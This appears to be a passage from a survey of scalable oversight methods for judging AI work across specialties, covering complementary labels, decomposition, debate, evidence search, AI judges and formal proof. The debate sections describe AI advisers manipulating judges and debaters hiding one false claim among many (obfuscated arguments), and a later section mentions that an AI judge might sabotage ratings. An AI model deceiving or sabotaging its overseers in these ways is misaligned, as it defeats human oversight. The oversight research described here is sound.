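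Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap. They suggest borrowing from research on complementary labels that relaxes the basic assumptions, though much of that research concerns training. In *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) note that earlier methods needed either complementary labels drawn uniformly or some ordinary labels to measure how uneven the draw was, and that these conditions often fail in practice. They offer a training method with a weaker assumption, but it doesn't correct a cardiologist's mistaken rule-outs.

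The hardest requirement to meet is that the question be multiple choice. Yin and colleagues argue that people can put some open questions into this form, as when engineers ask which part of a program contains a bug. But even if each engineer truthfully reports that their part works, the bug may be in the interface between two parts. A treatment plan is even harder to put into this form because it can contain several kinds of mistake at once. Ruling out heart disease eliminates one diagnosis, whereas finding nothing wrong with the heart drugs eliminates only one kind of mistake. A project could ask a narrower question, such as which of five antidepressants suits this patient, but the same psychiatrist would probably judge all five.

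### One answer at a time

Even if every assumption holds, an estimate of average accuracy doesn't show which answers are right. A system that is 70% accurate with four possible answers gets 30 out of every 100 questions wrong, and the estimate is the same whichever 30 they are. A single complementary label, which rules out one answer, proves the system wrong if it gave that answer, but is otherwise inconclusive. If the system avoided the ruled-out answer, which happens 90% of the time, the chance that it was right rises from 70% to 0.7/0.9, or 78%. With 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20%, the chance rises only to 21%.

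That may be enough for a developer checking whether a new model is better than the last one, but not for a doctor with one patient, who should ask a specialist in the condition the AI system named and perhaps specialists in the closest alternative diagnoses.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) addresses the doctor's kind of problem, in which a person has to decide whether to accept one answer. The person puts a series of checks to the AI system and accepts the answer only if it passes them all. Each check has a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through, and the limit must hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation. If the limit is 30% and the person carries out the checks correctly, a false answer will pass five of them at most 0.24% of the time. The method can also account for checks done incorrectly, but its user has to supply both the rate at which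 a check misses false claims and the rate at which people perform it wrongly. For a question that crosses several specialties, somebody would first have to measure these rates.

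## Tools that help a judge work beyond a specialty

Complementary labels are used with specialists who each know only one field. Other methods try to help an evaluator judge work they couldn't judge unaided, by breaking it into smaller questions, having AI systems argue about it, finding evidence or checking the logic by computer. If one physician with the right tools could judge the whole treatment plan, a close match between specialty and output would matter much less.

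### Breaking a task into smaller questions

Decomposition replaces a question the evaluator can't answer with several that they can. Few physicians could say whether the treatment plan is safe as a whole, but almost any could look up whether a dose is within the recommended range or whether two drugs interact. A plan with five drugs has ten pairs to look up, which is tedious but doesn't require a cardiologist. AI developers can use the same idea in training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes iterated amplification as combining answers to easier questions into a training signal for a harder one.

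The method relies on the assumption that if all the small answers are right, the answer to the whole question will be too. This fails if a question is missing, as with the rubric that covered doses but not interactions. So although decomposition removes the need for one judge who knows every specialty, someone still has to know what to ask. It also helps little with questions that don't divide, such as whether relief from depression is worth the risk of bleeding.

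In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini split each task into about nine smaller ones and answered them. It flagged about a fifth, where its confidence was low, for members of the public to answer, and then combined all the answers. Compared with people working unaided, this method was 25 percentage points more accurate on questions about long texts, 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 points on factual questions that required a web search. It was 41.7 points less accurate on graduate-level science questions. The experiment used only 191 tasks from eight sources, so each figure comes from a small number of questions.

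Accuracy didn't change on three tests of spotting deception. In some of these tasks, people had to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. The model broke down the topic of the conversation rather than that judgment, and produced questions about, for example, gardening advice. People could answer them all correctly without learning whether the AI system was deceiving anyone.

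### Two AI systems and a judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones, because the other system can point out what is wrong with them. If a treatment plan included a dangerous pair of drugs, one system could object to the pair, and the judge would only have to decide whether the objection is sound.

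Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds, in arguments of up to 150 words, and software checked whether their quotations came from the story. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement called consultancy.

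| Help given to the judge | People's accuracy | AI judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One AI adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who can read the stories score about 89% on questions this hard, so debate gave human judges most of what they would have learned by reading. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

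The judges in this experiment couldn't see the text that the debaters could quote to them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested debate when the judge could see everything the debaters saw but was less capable. They used AI models as judges and nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also usually beat letting the judge answer alone, though judges did even better when they read the article themselves. When the judge could see everything, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and the weakest judge did worse with it.

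A nephrologist's advantage over a cardiologist consists partly of facts that somebody can quote, like those in the hidden story. It also includes a trained sense of which facts matter in a particular patient, which is much harder to put into a debate. The 2024 results suggest that debate can supply the facts, but they give less reason to think it can replace the training.

### Scoring the methods themselves

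Researchers have also disagreed about how to compare such methods. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) show that the obvious measure, how often the judge reaches the right answer, can mislead. One of the models they tried chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would be very accurate while providing no oversight.

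They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by telling the truth. If p is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the system argues for it, and q is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the system argues for that instead, the measure is

agent score difference = log p − log q.

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so honesty is the better strategy. For the judge who believes everything, p and q are both 1 and the difference is zero. In a small trial with 100 school arithmetic problems, debate scored highest of the methods tested. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because the adviser could manipulate the judge. The trial used only one AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, and school arithmetic is far from the specialist questions that make oversight hard.

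### What the judge still has to know

Later experiments tested judges on subjects they knew little about or already had strong opinions on. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their average accuracy to 70.1%, while working with a single adviser did not improve it. AI judges told to adopt particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

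Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a pair of statements, one true and one false. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while a single adviser didn't help. The gain was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which is too small to rule guessing out. Panels that weighted their members' votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

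The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models had far more knowledge of the topics than the human judges did, so they had less to gain.

A judge who knows very little may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure of an answer, AI systems persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. Each conversation involved only one AI system, so an opponent might have exposed some of the falsehoods, but the result weakens the hope that truth has a natural advantage. Confidence was also an unreliable sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least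 90% confidence were wrong.

A judge can make up for some missing knowledge by checking a critic's claims. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a project could save money by asking for one good critique.

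Debate therefore relieves the judge of much of the work of finding errors, but the judge still needs enough knowledge to check the errors that others find. A cardiologist can check a claim that two drugs interact by looking it up in a reference book. But if the debaters disagree about whether a proof in a distant branch of mathematics uses a theorem correctly, the cardiologist can do little except choose the debater who sounds more convincing.

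### Flaws that neither side can find

Even a well-informed judge may be unable to settle a debate if the flaw is somewhere in a very long argument. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a debater breaks a false conclusion into many claims, only one of which is false, and neither side can feasibly work out which one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example that uses prime numbers. To pass off 8,633 (89 × 97) as prime, for instance, a debater could make ten claims: no number from 2 to 10 divides it, none from 11 to 20 does, and so on up to 92. Only the claim about 81 to 90 is false. Anyone can find the false claim here, but no known method could find it in a reasonable time for a number a thousand digits long. A quick test can still show that such a number isn't prime, so the opponent would know that one of the claims was false without being able to say which.

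The judge can't tell this opponent from one who has lost the argument and won't admit it. Guessing doesn't help the opponent much, because it would pick the false claim one time in ten and would have to guess again when the debater split that range into ten smaller ones.

In response, the paper has the opponent estimate the probability that each claim is true instead of finding the false one. An opponent who knows that one claim in ten is false, but not which, can give each a 90% probability. The other debater can win only by showing that one of these estimates is wrong, and can't, because they don't know where the flaw is either. If the claims were independent, all ten would be true only 35% of the time, so the judge has good reason to reject the conclusion. If all the claims were true, an honest debater could choose any of them and show that 90% was too low.

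The guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on very small changes in the probabilities. Many long arguments may not meet this condition, since one faulty step can make a thousand-step argument fail. The reply is also a mathematical result about ideal debaters. Khan and colleagues limited each argument to 150 words and Carro and colleagues to 100, which left little room to hide a flaw, so their experiments provide almost no evidence about how often obfuscation would happen in practice.

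### When help becomes a reason to stop checking

An AI system can also find evidence for an evaluator, who then makes the decision. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. Human evaluators recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

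The AI rater judged each sentence up to 50 times, and Jain and colleagues measured its confidence by the share of verdicts that matched. They gave people the 280 sentences on which confidence was 62% or lower. The AI rater was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and the people's majority verdict was right on 71.3%. Using the people's verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

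Other kinds of help worked less well. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences, split by whether the AI rater's verdict was right.

| Shown to the evaluator | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |
| Two such cases, arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

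Evaluators who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much. They followed the AI even when it was wrong, which roughly cancelled out the benefit of following it when it was right. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because evaluators still had to reach their own verdict.

After the evaluators had more practice, their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped significantly. Seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. If specialists resemble practised evaluators, a tool that helps a layperson could make a specialist less accurate.

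Searching for evidence can make people rely too much on an AI system. In *Confirmation Bias*, a paper for the AAAI conference on AI, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions on surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

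Participants with GPT-4's suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people could have done as well by accepting all of them. Specialists who reviewed the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. An evaluator outside their specialty has the same difficulty, because they may not know what evidence against an answer would look like.

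Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model beat both the model and people working alone. They suggest that on factual questions, many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of both the questions they know and the ones they don't. Together they would be right 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% of the time, nine percentage points more than the model alone, even though the person never catches a mistake on an unfamiliar question.

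A useful test of any assistant is how often people correct the AI system when it is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 3,957 items, including cases of deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. When Claude Sonnet was wrong, panels of three unaided people were right 36.7% of the time. Panels who saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a reason, were right only 20.6% of the time. With a form of decomposition using Gemini, the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy changed by at most two percentage points because people did better when the AI was right. A project that measured only overall accuracy would therefore have missed this decline. The comparison can't prove that the help caused all of it.

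Shi and colleagues also couldn't reliably tell when to use the human verdict. Accuracy would have risen from 65.3% to 78.0% if they had picked the right verdict whenever either the people or Sonnet gave it. But across 260 combinations of data and methods, even the best ways of choosing averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two sources. Choosing by confidence worked for Jain and colleagues because their AI rater was usually less confident when it was wrong. But in Xu and colleagues' deception tests, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

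### AI judges

A project could also use an AI system as the judge. One AI judge can assess the cardiac, renal and psychiatric parts of a treatment plan together, which no single specialist in the earlier examples could do well. AI models also contain a great deal of specialist knowledge, as Beam's scores on biology tests showed. An AI judge can therefore remove much of the need for a person in each specialty, provided that its mistakes differ from those of the system it judges.

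AI models often make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. By the formula for correlated evaluators given earlier, the two models together count as 1.25 independent judges, and a model with a human panel counts as 1.42. Different companies built the two models, so choosing a judge from another developer isn't enough to make it independent. The human evaluators were members of the public. Specialists would probably be more accurate, but it is unknown whether their errors would overlap less with an AI model's.

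AI judges have biases too. Huyen describes experiments from 2023 in which GPT-4 and an early Claude model favoured their own answers, and others in which AI judges preferred answers of about 100 words that contained factual errors over correct answers half as long. These biases may be weaker in newer models, but a project can easily check for them by swapping the order of answers or hiding their source.

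Jain and colleagues give two further reasons to keep people involved. An AI judge might sabotage the ratings, and people would have to be consulted about what they want in new situations. Neither reason requires a cardiologist to check every item. A project could have an AI judge rate every output and ask specialists to check a random sample, including outputs the judge approved. If specialists saw only the outputs with low-confidence ratings, they would never find the judge's high-confidence mistakes.

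### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof can remove the need to trust anyone's reading of an argument. The author writes the statement and every step of its proof in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however long the argument is. The checker needs no knowledge of the subject and checks a proof about prime numbers the same way as one about quantum fields.

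People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended, and they can easily get this wrong. In Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A reader who doesn't know these conventions may misread a statement. A statement may also assume something impossible, in which case any conclusion follows. Gemini's research agent solved misread versions of Erdős problems, and a checker would have accepted correct proofs of those versions. The reader therefore needs to know both the formal language and the specialty's definitions, but has far less to read.

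A proof can be far longer than the theorem it proves. In group theory, finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as prime numbers are for whole numbers. One theorem classifies them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. That list is fairly short, but the human proof takes about 15,000 pages. On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* and described how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, produced it in 24 days.

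Axiom Math also reports there that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Even specialists in the subject, who had relied on these arguments for years, had not caught everything. Mathematicians no longer have to trust 15,000 pages, but a group theorist still has to check the formal definitions. If one of the 26 exceptions were defined too loosely, the formal theorem could be true but weaker than the one mathematicians meant.

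On the same day, OpenAI released an AI-written, computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had used the theory for decades without such a proof. A proof checker can confirm that an object satisfies a formal definition, but experts have to decide whether that definition captures what physicists and mathematicians mean by a quantum theory.

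A committee of five outside experts accepted the result in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) and a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems from the same month. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) records that the committee also said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A proof checker can't detect missing credit, because it tests only whether each step is valid. Detecting it takes someone who knows the literature, as it did when human referees graded AI proofs for First Proof. Judging how much a result achieves also takes knowledge of the subject. This one settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

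Most AI outputs have no formal standard to meet. Huyen gives the example of an essay, since nobody can write down exactly what makes one good. The same is true of legal strategy, a reply to someone in distress, and the judgement that a research question is worth asking. Software is partly an exception, because a computer can check a proof that a program meets its specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification is the right one.

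Medicine is harder because its premises come from observation. A computer could prove that no two drugs in the treatment plan appear together in a table of dangerous interactions, but not that the table is complete or that this patient would rather accept some risk of bleeding than stay depressed.
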